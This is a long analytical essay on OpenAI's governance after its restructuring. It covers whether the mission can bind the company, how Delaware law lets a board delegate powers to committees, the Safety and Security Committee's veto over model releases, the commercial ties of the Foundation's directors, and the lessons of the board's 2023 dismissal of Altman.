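A product that OpenAI launches mainly to make money can serve the mission's intended outcome if the profits fund useful safety research and the product does less harm than the research prevents. In 2025, OpenAI's lawyers made a related argument about investment. They wrote that GPT-3 had needed over 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1, and that without more capital OpenAI would lose to companies that had no commitment to safe and beneficial AI. The Charter neither forbids such a product nor requires OpenAI to spend the profits on safety. A committee could ask for a budget that ties safety spending to the product's profits.

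The directors' motives are harder to judge. One test is whether they would still want the product if another donor paid for the research. If they would, the research is not their real reason. That would not make an ordinary launch improper, but the mission-only rule would apply if the product raised a safety issue. The directors might then argue that revenue for safety research serves the mission and is not a shareholder interest. A committee should be wary of that argument because, like OpenAI's case for advertising, it would justify almost any profitable product.

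A military contract is harder to judge, because the Charter has no clause on military work. Supporters could argue that defending a democracy benefits humanity, and opponents could answer that the people on the other side are part of humanity too. The general aim doesn't settle this, and the rule against uses that "harm humanity" doesn't either. That rule would forbid almost every weapon if it means harming some people, but almost none if it means harming humankind as a whole.

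The phrase "unduly concentrate power" is more useful, because a committee could ask which uses the contract allows, whether OpenAI could detect and stop other uses, and who oversees the customer. Software for translating manuals would pass, but a system that helped a government track its political opponents would not, even if the government were elected. OpenAI already has a contract with the Pentagon, and Not for Private Gain has asked it to reveal whether the Safety and Security Committee reviewed that contract. The answer depends partly on whether such a contract counts as a safety and security matter, and OpenAI has not publicly explained how it defines that term.

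In the third case, a rival is ahead in the race to AGI. Here the Charter does contain a specific rule, stop-and-assist, but OpenAI could avoid it in several ways. OpenAI would judge whether the rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious, and it could deny that the rival is ahead. According to Not for Private Gain, Altman recently said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. That forecast makes the promise more urgent, but it also gives OpenAI a reason to claim that nobody else will reach AGI first. The Charter also describes a single leading project, but several could be close at once. If the leader were careless about safety, stop-and-assist would not apply, and OpenAI could cite the technical leadership clause as a reason to catch up.

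Stopping would also be expensive for the charity. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI Group shares, so its directors could persuade themselves that protecting the share price protects the mission. A breach would be fairly clear if OpenAI's own forecasts put a rival ahead, its safety staff considered that rival careful, and the board carried on without discussing the promise. In less clear cases, OpenAI could probably dispute that it had broken the promise. Not for Private Gain calls on OpenAI to describe in its first annual mission report what it has done to prepare. The Mission and Strategy Committee could decide in advance who estimates a rival's progress, what "value-aligned" means and what help OpenAI would give.

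### Is the mission too vague to bind anyone?

The three cases give some support to the view that the mission cannot bind anyone. "Benefits" has no measure or baseline, and "all of humanity" includes people whose interests conflict. The mission also concerns a technology that, by OpenAI's definition, may not exist yet, so nobody can yet prove that the mission has failed. A competent lawyer could defend nearly any decision as a step towards the mission, and a court reluctant to second-guess directors would probably accept that defence. Ebrahim's worry about safety is one example of this problem.

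Specific clauses may bind OpenAI where the general aim cannot, because people can find out whether a director had a stake in a deal or whether OpenAI closed a safety programme, even if they disagree about what benefits humanity. However, most of these clauses are in the Charter, which OpenAI may be able to rewrite. The Foundation's certificate is harder to change, but it contains the vaguest aim. The main specific clauses outside the Charter are the words on private gain in the Foundation's certificate and the mission-only rule for safety decisions in OpenAI Group's certificate.

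The general aim has also had some effect of its own. OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The open letter Not for Private Gain argued that giving up control would be a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the charitable purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California relied on that purpose, vague as it is, to resist the change, and OpenAI then kept the nonprofit in control. However, no court ruled on the question, and the attorneys general had unusual leverage over the deal.

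The committee is much less likely to be able to use the general aim to decide whether OpenAI should launch a particular product or sign a particular contract. For decisions of that size, it would have to write its own tests in advance, because a board can usually find a test that supports a choice it has already made.

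## What powers a committee can hold

Tests written in advance would help a mission committee only if someone had to act on the results. Whether anyone does depends on the authority the board has given the committee, which Delaware law mostly leaves to the board.

### Delegation under Delaware law

Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a corporation's board can delegate nearly all of its authority to committees of one or more directors. A committee has only the powers that a board resolution or the bylaws (the corporation's internal rules) give it. Because the Mission and Strategy Committee has no public charter, much about its powers is unknown.

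For corporations formed since July 1996, including OpenAI's nonprofit, the section sets two limits. A committee cannot adopt, amend or repeal a bylaw. It also cannot approve, or recommend to stockholders, a step that the statute requires them to vote on, such as most mergers. The second limit does not cover the election or removal of directors.

The committee rules in section 141 of Delaware's corporation statute apply to OpenAI's nonprofit unless its certificate of incorporation departs from them. A Delaware charity is normally a nonstock corporation, which has members instead of stockholders, and for decades lawyers were unsure which parts of the statute applied to it, as Zeberkiewicz and Rohrbacher (2011) explain in *New Day for Nonstock Corporations*. Before 1967, almost none of section 141 covered nonprofits. The legislature extended the section to them that year, dropped the provision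 in 1969 and restored an improved version in 1970. In 2010 it added a translation rule for the whole statute, the Delaware Code's *§ 114 Application of chapter to nonstock corporations* (2019), under which "stockholders" means members and "board of directors" means the governing body. Section 141(j) contains a similar rule for that section.

The second limit is hard to apply to charities. A charity's members may be a handful of people, or just its directors, and the statute may not require their vote on matters that stockholders would decide. Section 141 alone therefore doesn't settle whether a committee could rewrite a charity's stated purpose. The older rule, for corporations formed before July 1996, is clearer because it bars committees from amending the certificate. Under either rule, a prudent board would not delegate a change of purpose to a committee.

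Subsection (j) also lets a nonstock corporation's certificate set up a different form of management. The U.S. Department of Justice pointed to this freedom in an opinion on whether the directors of RFE/RL, a nonprofit broadcaster, could let the President of the United States choose new directors. *Beyond the Board* (2019) lists Delaware among the states where a nonprofit can put non-directors on committees that exercise the board's powers. So OpenAI's nonprofit could probably give an outside expert a vote on a mission committee with board powers, but it might have to amend its certificate first.

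Delegation also reduces the number of directors needed for a decision. According to OpenAI Report Card, a website by critics of the company, the Foundation's board has eleven members. Under Delaware's default rules, six of them make a quorum and four of those six can carry a vote. If the board delegates the decision to a committee of five, three make a quorum and two of those three can carry the vote.

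### Four levels of authority

A committee can have one of four levels of authority over a decision, listed here from weakest to strongest. Delaware law does not use these labels, and a committee's level of authority can vary by subject.

1. **Discuss:** the committee hears about a plan and asks questions, but management can go ahead whatever it thinks.
2. **Recommend:** the committee takes a position and sends it to the full board, which can reject it.
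3. **Approve or block:** the plan cannot go ahead without the committee's consent. This is an approval right.
4. **Act for the board:** the committee's decision counts as the board's decision, with no further vote.

A committee with an approval right can block a contract but cannot sign a better one in its place. Even so, the step from the second level to the third is probably the largest, and another part of the statute reflects this. When a controlling stockholder does business with the company it controls, section 144 of the Delaware Code lets the directors gain protection from lawsuits by having a committee of disinterested directors approve the deal, but only if the board expressly gave the committee authority to negotiate the deal, or oversee the negotiation, and to reject it. Approval by a committee that could only comment would not protect the directors in this way.

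OpenAI's structure also limits a Foundation committee, which can use only the powers that the Foundation has. OpenAI Group is a separate corporation with its own board. The Foundation appoints that board and must consent to a few structural changes, but it has no general right to approve OpenAI Group's contracts or prices. Even if the Foundation's board delegated everything it could to the Mission and Strategy Committee, the committee could not veto a product. To do so, it would need a right against OpenAI Group itself, in a contract or in OpenAI Group's certificate. The Safety and Security Committee was promised such a right.

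### How the Safety and Security Committee gained its powers

The Safety and Security Committee began at the second level. When OpenAI announced it in May 2024, its job was to make recommendations to the full board. Four directors, including Altman, led it. Five employees also sat on it: OpenAI's chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. The employees knew the subject well, but they were helping to review processes they ran themselves. OpenAI also said it would consult outside experts, including two former cybersecurity officials.

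On 15 September 2024, the board set out the committee's authority in a unanimous written consent, which lets directors act without a meeting if all of them agree. Altman was a director, so he must have agreed. OpenAI has not published the consent, but its agreement with the California Attorney General quotes one passage, under which the committee's authority includes "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of the nonprofit and the companies it controls, "with respect to model development and deployment".

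That passage describes oversight but not a veto. The veto is in paragraph 11 of the California agreement, which states that the committee "has and will continue to have" authority to require safeguards, up to halting a model's release. The committee can do this even when a model is within the risk thresholds for release, so it can be stricter than the company's own policy. The word "has" implies that the committee held this power before the restructuring, but an outsider cannot tell where the power came from without seeing the full consent.

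After the restructuring, OpenAI Group had its own board, so a resolution of the Foundation's board was no longer enough. Under paragraph 9, OpenAI Group and the Foundation would sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. OpenAI agreed to send the contract promptly to the attorney general and to give his office advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. These terms should protect the committee better than a resolution would, because a board can normally revoke its own resolutions. But Not for Private Gain points out that OpenAI has revealed nothing about the contractual right, including whether it is still in place.

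The best public evidence of how the committee uses its powers comes from its chair, Kolter, who sits on the Foundation's board but not OpenAI Group's. He testified in Musk v. Altman on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, he said, its requests for information or more data before its final review had ended up delaying the model. He also said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

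This is good evidence that the committee does more than discuss, but Kolter was testifying about a committee he chairs, so he had some interest in making it look effective. Not for Private Gain found no details of when or why the committee used these powers, so the two requests may have come before OpenAI promised the contract. The lack of resistance could mean that management accepts the committee's authority, or that the committee asked only for delays that were easy to accept. It is also a little odd that a committee able to order a halt "requested" a delay, although people with that kind of power often ask first.

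No resolution, contract or testimony about the Mission and Strategy Committee's authority is public, so an outsider cannot say which of the four levels it has reached on any subject.

### What a committee needs to use its authority

A committee cannot halt a release it does not know about. At the Musk trial, Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others the model did not need one. Piedmont Exedra reported that Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofits, said a board could not accept such conduct. His opinion assumed facts that the lawyer still had to prove. But if managers misled a board in this way, its formal powers over the release would be of little use.

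The California agreement therefore gives Kolter, as chair of the Safety and Security Committee, the right to observe all meetings of OpenAI Group's board and its committees. He also receives everything that OpenAI Group regularly shares with its directors, plus any further information they get on the safety and security of AI. The agreement gives no such right to the chair of the Mission and Strategy Committee. Any members of that committee who also sit on OpenAI Group's board will see much of the same material, but managers prepare it to help directors run the business. A mission committee might need something else, such as an estimate of who would lose access to a product under a proposed contract.

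Kolter's information rights cover what reaches OpenAI Group's board. They would not help with a problem that managers had missed or kept from the board, so a committee also needs to hear from staff directly. In October 2026, a week after OpenAI dismissed them from their safety and alignment jobs, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the Safety and Security Committee in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They claimed that the company's communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute, but a committee that heard only from managers would struggle to check it. They also addressed the letter to a "Mission Advisory Council", but it is unclear what that is, and nothing public connects it with the Mission and Strategy Committee.

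OpenAI Group must provide, without charge, the people and resources that the Foundation reasonably requires for its mission, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is required. This obligation covers the whole mission, so the Foundation could use it to staff either committee. Yet Not for Private Gain found no public evidence of any employees dedicated to overseeing OpenAI Group, although the Foundation had hired people to make grants. In his testimony, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and OpenAI Group the part that "ensures safety". If the committees are short of staff, the reason may be that the Foundation's board has not asked for any.

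Employees borrowed from the company may be poor checks on it because their careers depend on it. A budget of its own would let a committee hire people from outside. This matters most for lawyers, since OpenAI Group's lawyers represent OpenAI Group, and a committee may need advice on whether it can refuse what OpenAI Group wants. Not for Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the nonprofit's board has its own counsel. Delaware law also gives directors a personal reason to want good advisers. Section 141(e) protects committee members who rely in good faith on experts the corporation chose with reasonable care. But it also protects members who rely in good faith on the company's own officers, so it does not push a committee to seek advice from outside management.

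Finally, the committee needs some control over its agenda. If managers choose what it sees, they can leave out the hard cases or bring them too late to change anything. A written list of matters that must come to the committee before anyone signs would prevent much of this. A committee that can only recommend, but has a firm right to see every large contract early, may achieve more than one that uses its veto too late.

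### Decisions outside the mission-only rule

Paragraph 8 of the California agreement concerns a clause in OpenAI Group's certificate that requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. They may not consider the stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The rule also covers members of the Safety and Security Committee when they act in that role. If a delay would make a model safer but cost OpenAI Group a billion dollars, the directors may not count the stockholders' loss as a reason to release it sooner.

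The rule does not cover the rest of the business, where the directors must balance the mission against the stockholders' interests. They do this when OpenAI Group sets the price of ChatGPT, decides which customers get a new model first, signs a partnership or lists its shares. The directors may then reasonably choose the more profitable option, as long as they have considered the mission.

These decisions can affect the mission as much as many safety decisions. In The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*, Ebrahim notes that Microsoft had invested over $13 billion in OpenAI by 2024 without getting a seat on the nonprofit's board. Late that year, other investors joined a $6.6 billion funding round. Ebrahim writes that their money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more traditional for-profit business. Those investors put pressure on the charity's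 control of the company through a financing contract, which most people would not ordinarily call a safety matter.

The boundary between the two kinds of decision is uncertain because OpenAI has not published its definition of "safety and security". For example, Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says* reports that OpenAI recently agreed to a partnership with the bank JPMorgan Chase that includes access to OpenAI's cybersecurity-focused models. Whether a bank should have such models seems to be a security question, but the price it pays does not. Under a narrow reading, the rule covers little beyond the testing, protection and release of models, while under a broad reading it could cover even a contract for more computing power, since that might speed up a race to AGI.

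OpenAI's two committees could sensibly divide their work along this boundary, though no public document shows that they do. The Safety and Security Committee would decide whether a model or a customer was too dangerous. The Mission and Strategy Committee would ask whether OpenAI's pricing, partnerships and corporate plans were spreading the benefits of AI or concentrating them. Many decisions would need review by both, and neither committee's approval of a partnership should count as the other's.

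A mission committee might add the most value in commercial decisions. In safety decisions, the mission already has legal priority, and a committee already has an approval right to defend it. In a pricing decision, the mission is one consideration among several, and the people presenting the plan will usually have calculated the revenue more carefully than the effect on humanity. The committee's members would also be free of the balancing duty when they acted for the Foundation, because a charity's directors owe their loyalty to its purpose. They could ask whether a deal serves the mission without weighing the answer against the stockholders' return.

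Safety arguably matters far more, since a catastrophe would make the price of ChatGPT irrelevant. That is a good reason to give the Safety and Security Committee the stronger powers and the first claim on staff. It is a weaker reason for a second committee to work on safety as well, when large commercial decisions may have nobody assigned to defend the mission. A more serious problem is that the mission committee would have less legal backing. If it objected to a profitable partnership, OpenAI Group's directors could agree that the mission would suffer somewhat and lawfully sign anyway. The committee's options would then depend on its level of authority.

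### An exclusive partnership at each level

Suppose a cloud-computing company offers OpenAI Group $20 billion worth of computing power in exchange for the exclusive right to sell OpenAI's most capable models to businesses for seven years. According to OpenAI Report Card, OpenAI signed a contract of the same size with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the California agreement. The offer would be tempting, because Mint reports that OpenAI has raised less than half of the $30 billion it first sought in its latest funding round.

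The partnership could serve the mission by funding research and free access to ChatGPT, but it could also harm the mission. The cloud company might refuse to supply its competitors or charge them more, which could conflict with OpenAI's commitment in its Charter to avoid uses of AI that unduly concentrate power. Exclusivity might also interfere with stop-and-assist, if sharing OpenAI's best models with a rival project would break the contract.

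If the committee can only discuss the deal, managers describe it and the members ask who would lose access and how OpenAI could get out. Good questions may embarrass managers into improving the terms, particularly if they expect the minutes to become public in a lawsuit. But this depends on the committee discussing the deal early, because once the two companies have agreed the main terms, managers can listen to the questions without changing anything.

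A committee with authority to recommend has to reach a view. It might advise the Foundation's board to support the deal only if exclusivity ends after two years and the contract exempts universities, public bodies and any project that OpenAI assists under the Charter. The board can disagree, but it would then have a written objection, and a sensible board would record its reasons. Even if the board agrees, it has limited power over the deal. A sale of material assets needs the Foundation's written approval, as does a "Deemed Liquidation Event" (a term that companies usually define to cover mergers and sales of the whole business), but a partnership does not. Lawyers could argue about whether a very broad exclusive licence counts as either a sale of material assets or a Deemed Liquidation Event. If it doesn't, the Foundation can press its view on OpenAI Group's directors and, as a last resort,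 try to replace them.

If the committee had an approval right, OpenAI Group would have to tell the cloud company that the deal needed the committee's consent, and managers would have a strong reason to consult the committee early. The committee could insist on the two-year limit even if OpenAI Group's board thought seven years was reasonable in return for the computing power. To have this right, the Foundation would need a contract with OpenAI Group like the one promised for the Safety and Security Committee. That contract would have to define which partnerships it covered, perhaps by value, length and degree of exclusivity. Otherwise, managers could avoid review by dividing a large deal into several small ones. The committee would also bear part of the blame if it refused a deal and OpenAI then ran short of computing power, which could make its members too cautious about refusing anything.

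A committee acting for the Foundation's board could do more, but it still could not sign the partnership, because the Foundation and OpenAI Group are different corporations. It could give or withhold the Foundation's consent if the deal needed it. It could also agree terms on the Foundation's behalf, such as a right for the charity's grantees to use the models. The board might also delegate to the committee its power to remove OpenAI Group's directors, although California's attorney general could object, since the agreement gives that power to the Foundation's board. A committee of OpenAI Group's own board could approve the partnership. Its members would be acting as OpenAI Group's directors, with a duty to weigh the mission against the stockholders' returns.

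The power to recommend is probably enough for most partnerships, if the committee sees the deal before the main terms are fixed. A veto over every large contract would draw a few part-time directors into running the business, which they would probably do badly. An approval right is easier to justify for terms that OpenAI could not easily undo, such as long exclusivity or a promise that conflicts with the Charter. The Foundation could ask OpenAI Group for a contract that grants an approval right over only those terms.

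## Who sits on the committee and whose interests they serve

An approval right is of little use if the directors who hold it have reasons of their own not to refuse. OpenAI has not said who sits on the Mission and Strategy Committee, but its members presumably come from the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors. The public record contains a good deal about those directors, including their jobs, what some of them own and who else they serve.

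### Independent of whom

Companies often call a director independent without saying from whom. A director is independent from management if they do not work for the company and do not owe their career to its chief executive. They are independent from investors if they neither own a large stake nor represent anyone who does, and have no legal duty to consider shareholders' returns. They are independent from customers if their own business does not buy from the company. Suppliers and partners raise the same problem, because they too gain or lose from the company's commercial decisions.

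A director can have one kind of independence without the others. Altman is OpenAI's chief executive, so he cannot be independent from management, but Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) reports that he holds no equity in OpenAI and that his fortune is in about 400 other companies. Several of those companies do business with OpenAI. OpenAI Report Card puts his stakes in roughly nine of them at more than $2 billion, including about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which has been in talks to sell power to OpenAI. Robin Vince, by contrast, has no job at OpenAI, but he runs BNY, a bank that is an OpenAI customer.

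OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, but it automatically excludes only employees and managers. Any other director counts as independent unless a relationship or interest "could compromise their judgment", and OpenAI Group's board decides whether one could, so directors judge their own colleagues. The promise to put only independent directors on three of OpenAI Group's committees comes with no stricter definition.

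The agreement sets no independence rule for the Mission and Strategy Committee, so the board could appoint Altman to it, as it did to the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Fortune (2024) noted that his role on the safety committee could attract scrutiny because Jan Leike had left OpenAI that month, accusing it of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products".

In September 2026, *Not for Private Gain* listed the commercial ties of the ten directors then serving. Six had a tie to OpenAI or its market.

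| Director | Position or background | Votes on OpenAI Group's board | Tie listed by Not for Private Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Chief executive of Sierra | Yes | Sierra builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Yes | Investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Yes | Quora's Poe platform is a major customer |
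| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Founder of Global Infrastructure Partners | Yes | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-centre fund |
| David Vélez | Chief executive of Nubank | Yes | Nubank is a customer |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of BNY | Yes | BNY is a customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | Yes | None |
| Paul Nakasone | Former head of the National Security Agency | Yes | None |
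| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Yes | None |
| Zico Kolter | Head of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon | No | None |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher and US government adviser | No | Joined after the list |

The share of OpenAI Group's directors with such ties has grown. When the restructuring closed in October 2025, Obsolete's *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* judged that four of the eight directors (Altman, Taylor, Ogunlesi and D'Angelo) plausibly did not qualify as independent. With Vélez and Vince, the count is now six of nine.

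A tie does not prove that a director has acted on it, and the ties differ in size. Not for Private Gain calls Nubank and BNY significant customers because OpenAI profiles them on its website, but the profiles don't show how much they spend. For a large bank, the amount could be trivial. A more realistic worry is a decision about who gets a powerful new model first, or at what price. The head of a bank has an interest in that decision, even if he intends to set that interest aside.

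Critics' more serious allegations concern deals in which directors have a personal financial stake. OpenAI Report Card says that Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hold equity in Cerebras, the chipmaker with which OpenAI signed its $20 billion contract, and it describes this and similar deals as a "pattern of self-dealing". A director can normally satisfy a conflict policy by declaring the stake and taking no part in the decision, but OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its policy, so outsiders cannot tell what the three were required to do.

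Commercial ties would be hard to avoid. The six directors with listed ties are the same six who run or founded large businesses, and most large businesses will have some dealings with OpenAI. When the OpenAI Foundation announced Vélez and Vince, it emphasised their business experience as well as their charitable work. Vélez founded Nubank, which has more than 135 million customers, and Vince spent 26 years at Goldman Sachs, including a period as chief risk officer. A board without such people would probably be worse, but a mission committee could do without them because its recommendations would go to a board that has plenty of them.

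### Nine directors with two loyalties

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also vote on OpenAI Group's board. Kolter was the only one without a vote there until 9 September 2026, when Christiano became the second. OpenAI Report Card's review of the agreement's first year gives the same figures, so the balance seems unchanged since then.

Christiano's appointment came about six weeks before a deadline. OpenAI had promised California that within a year of the restructuring "at least one current NFP director", besides the Safety and Security Committee's chair, would serve only on the nonprofit's board. On its website, OpenAI described this as a second director who would "transition" to the Foundation's board alone. That suggests a sitting director would give up a vote on OpenAI Group's board, leaving one fewer shared director and one more who served only the nonprofit. OpenAI instead added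 Christiano, a newcomer, and left all nine shared directors in place. This probably satisfies the agreement, since "current" can mean a director who is serving when the deadline arrives. Even OpenAI Report Card, which calls the step the "bare minimum", accepts that it met the requirement.

The OpenAI Foundation also made Christiano a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board. He remains a technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of matters involving OpenAI and out of all model evaluations. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, but in his statement on joining the board, he wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. No definition of independence requires a willingness to criticize a company publicly when joining its board,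 though this may matter more than having no contract with the company.

Kolter and Christiano would be a majority on a committee of three. On a committee of four they could block a proposal but not pass one, and on a committee of five the other three could outvote them, though the two would still win if only three members attended. Only nine of the 165 possible three-member committees drawn from eleven directors include both men, so a nonprofit-only majority is unlikely to arise by chance. Both already serve on the Safety and Security Committee, so a second committee would also add heavily to their workload.

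The board would have more candidates to choose from if it cared more about avoiding commercial ties than about avoiding overlap with OpenAI Group's board. Not for Private Gain lists no commercial ties for Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone, Seligman and Kolter, who could form a committee of four. That committee would include no customers, but three of its members are also directors of OpenAI Group and so have duties to shareholders.

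OpenAI defends the overlap by saying it will "avoid fragmented governance" and help the mission and commercial success advance together. It has not spelled out the argument, but a reasonable version is that if the boards had no members in common, the Foundation's directors might demand things the company could not do, or learn of a decision only after OpenAI Group had made it. Each board could also blame the other when something went wrong. Shared directors know the business, and they can vote for the mission when OpenAI Group makes decisions.

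This argument is weak on knowledge, because OpenAI already has another way to inform directors. Kolter and Christiano attend OpenAI Group's board meetings without a vote, and nothing obvious prevents more directors from doing the same. The argument is stronger on votes, because a shared director can vote against a contract, while an observer can only object to it. However, when voting on an ordinary commercial matter at OpenAI Group, a shared director also has to weigh the shareholders' interests.

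Critics argue that one person cannot be loyal to both organisations when their interests differ. In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a member of a coalition called Eyes on OpenAI, said there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest". One could arise from the OpenAI Foundation's right to free staff and resources from OpenAI Group. Suppose the OpenAI Foundation wants fifty engineers to check the company's work. The nine should request as many as the charity's mission reasonably requires, but as directors of OpenAI Group they should also consider that shareholders would be paying the salaries. If they ask for only five engineers, or none, outsiders cannot tell which organisation's interests they put first.

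Overlap also weakens the Foundation's strongest power over the company, which is to hire and fire OpenAI Group's directors. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the campaign against the restructuring, pointed out to Obsolete that this power means much less when the same people sit on both boards. With all eleven directors present, Kolter and Christiano would need four of the other nine to join them in removing anyone, and those nine would be voting on a colleague or on themselves. Todor Markov, another former employee, thought the directors' duty to the mission made the overlap somewhat less of a problem, because it gives the attorneys general something to enforce. However, they can mostly enforce it only after a decision has been made, and doing so is difficult when a director can give a respectable reason for either choice.

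Some critics wanted to separate OpenAI's charity from the company completely. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re OpenAI's Violations of Charitable Trust* asked California to move the charity's assets to one or more separate nonprofits under a "genuinely independent board". Route Fifty describes the precedent of Blue Cross of California, which began as a nonprofit, transferred assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s, and then gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. A separate foundation would have had no divided loyalties, but it might also have had no control over OpenAI, a large loss for a mission that depends on what the company builds. In its 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI rejected a petition's charges and wrote that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations".

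California settled for requiring directors who serve on both boards to take an annual course on the duties they owe to each. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer teaches it with outside lawyers who specialise in corporate and nonprofit governance. The outside lawyers matter because the compliance officer works for the company, whose interests may conflict with the charity's. Under the agreement, the course is meant to ensure that directors' "duties are to the mission, not to private or other interests". This is simpler than the law, which lets OpenAI Group's directors weigh shareholders' interests in everything except safety and security. The training should help directors recognise conflicts of interest, but it does not remove them.

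### The board that dismissed Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI had a single board, at the nonprofit, and its directors owed nothing to shareholders. Many critics want the same for the present board. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman as directors. Four days later OpenAI decided to rehire both men. The board had the independence and the legal power to act, so the reversal must have happened because it lacked something else.

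A committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's removal. The firm read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the old board acted because trust between it and Altman had broken down, not because of concerns about safety, the pace of OpenAI's work, its finances or its statements to investors and customers. The firm also found that the old board had described its reasons accurately in public and had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

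WilmerHale was more critical of how the directors handled the dismissal. They acted quickly, without notifying key stakeholders in advance, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. They believed that dismissing him would ease problems inside the company and did not foresee that it would destabilise OpenAI. The new board then expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman. The summary deserves some caution because it came from a board with an interest in closing the matter, and readers cannot check it against the interviews.

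Natasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, testified in a video deposition played at the trial of Musk v. Altman in May 2026. Piedmont Exedra reported that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit structure when she joined the board in 2018, but that it depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed. She described resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior staff. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She also described growing doubts about whether the board was meaningfully overseeing the for-profit arm when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

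McCauley was defending her own decision, and Musk's side had reason to want the jury to hear her account, but it is broadly compatible with WilmerHale's. A board may have no particular complaint about a product and yet be unable to oversee product safety because it does not believe what it is told about products. If she is right, the directors could not show that they were getting bad information without an inquiry, and an inquiry would have depended largely on people who reported to Altman.

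David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and Musk's expert witness on nonprofit governance, told the jury that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important jobs. He said it would be unacceptable for a chief executive not to give the board complete and reliable information. He also criticised Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 and the 2025 restructuring, saying that in both the nonprofit gave up significant value without properly evaluating what it received in return. Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour, and they still had to prove the facts on which his opinions were based.

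OpenAI disputes this picture. In its 2025 letter, it said that many of its critics' legal arguments, including some that Musk was already pursuing in court, "collapse under a fair account of the facts". It says that independent financial advisers advised the Foundation's directors on the restructuring, and that the directors approved the terms unanimously. According to Delaware News (2025), Delaware's attorney general hired her own counsel and the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal. At the trial, a lawyer for Microsoft asked Schizer whether a lack of money kept OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission, given that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion. Schizer replied that it could have had more. The exchange does little to weaken his point about process, since a large stake does not show that anyone had worked out beforehand what a fair one would be.

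Supporters of shared directors can argue from this episode that an independent board nearly wrecked the company because it was too far from the business to predict how people would react. Critics can point out that Altman is still chief executive, while only D'Angelo remains from the board that dismissed and rehired him. Two independent directors resigned after Altman's return. Directors who remember this may hesitate to oppose management, even if they are formally independent.

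Better support would probably have changed the outcome more than greater independence would have. WilmerHale's review took three months. A few part-time directors could not have done that work themselves, but they could have hired a similar firm in October instead of leaving their successors to do so in December. They might then have found that the evidence justified dismissal, and had something to show employees and investors when they announced it. Or they might have concluded, as WilmerHale later did, that the evidence did not require dismissal, and tried something less drastic.

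### Expertise and staff

Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI until late 2024, testified that the directors who joined after Altman's return did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. Kolter, Nakasone and Christiano have since brought much of that experience to the board. But all three serve on the Safety and Security Committee, and a mission committee would need expertise in more than safety.

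Someone on the committee should understand what OpenAI's models can do and may soon be able to do, which is an argument for including either Kolter or Christiano. The committee would also need a lawyer who knows charities, to tell it when a deal gives away something that belongs to the mission, and someone who can value such a deal. Seligman and Ogunlesi have some of that knowledge, though Ogunlesi's firm invests in AI data centres. The largest gap is in expertise on who gains and loses from a new technology. Desmond-Hellmann has worked on getting health care to people poorly served by markets, but judging by their published biographies, none of the eleven is mainly an economist or an expert on work and wages. A committee could hire such experts or invite them to meetings.

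Staff matter more than any single appointment, because directors with other full-time jobs will rely on briefings that others write. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. Those hires and later ones work on operations, finance and grants. The board announced a search for an executive director that month but still had not appointed anyone to lead the staff by the time of Not for Private Gain's September review. The group asked OpenAI to choose somebody who understands oversight of the company as well as philanthropy. An executive director who knows only grants would probably treat the mission committee as a distraction.

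A mission committee could work with very few people. One analyst could follow OpenAI Group's plans and write a second paper on each large proposal, describing who would benefit and who would be shut out. A lawyer on call could advise only the committee. For the biggest transactions, the committee would need money for an outside valuation or inquiry. All of this would be inexpensive by the Foundation's standards. Schizer estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 from the Musk case, which at his rate is 200 to 250 hours of work. The higher figure is less than 0.05 per cent of the $1 billion that the Foundation planned to spend in a year.

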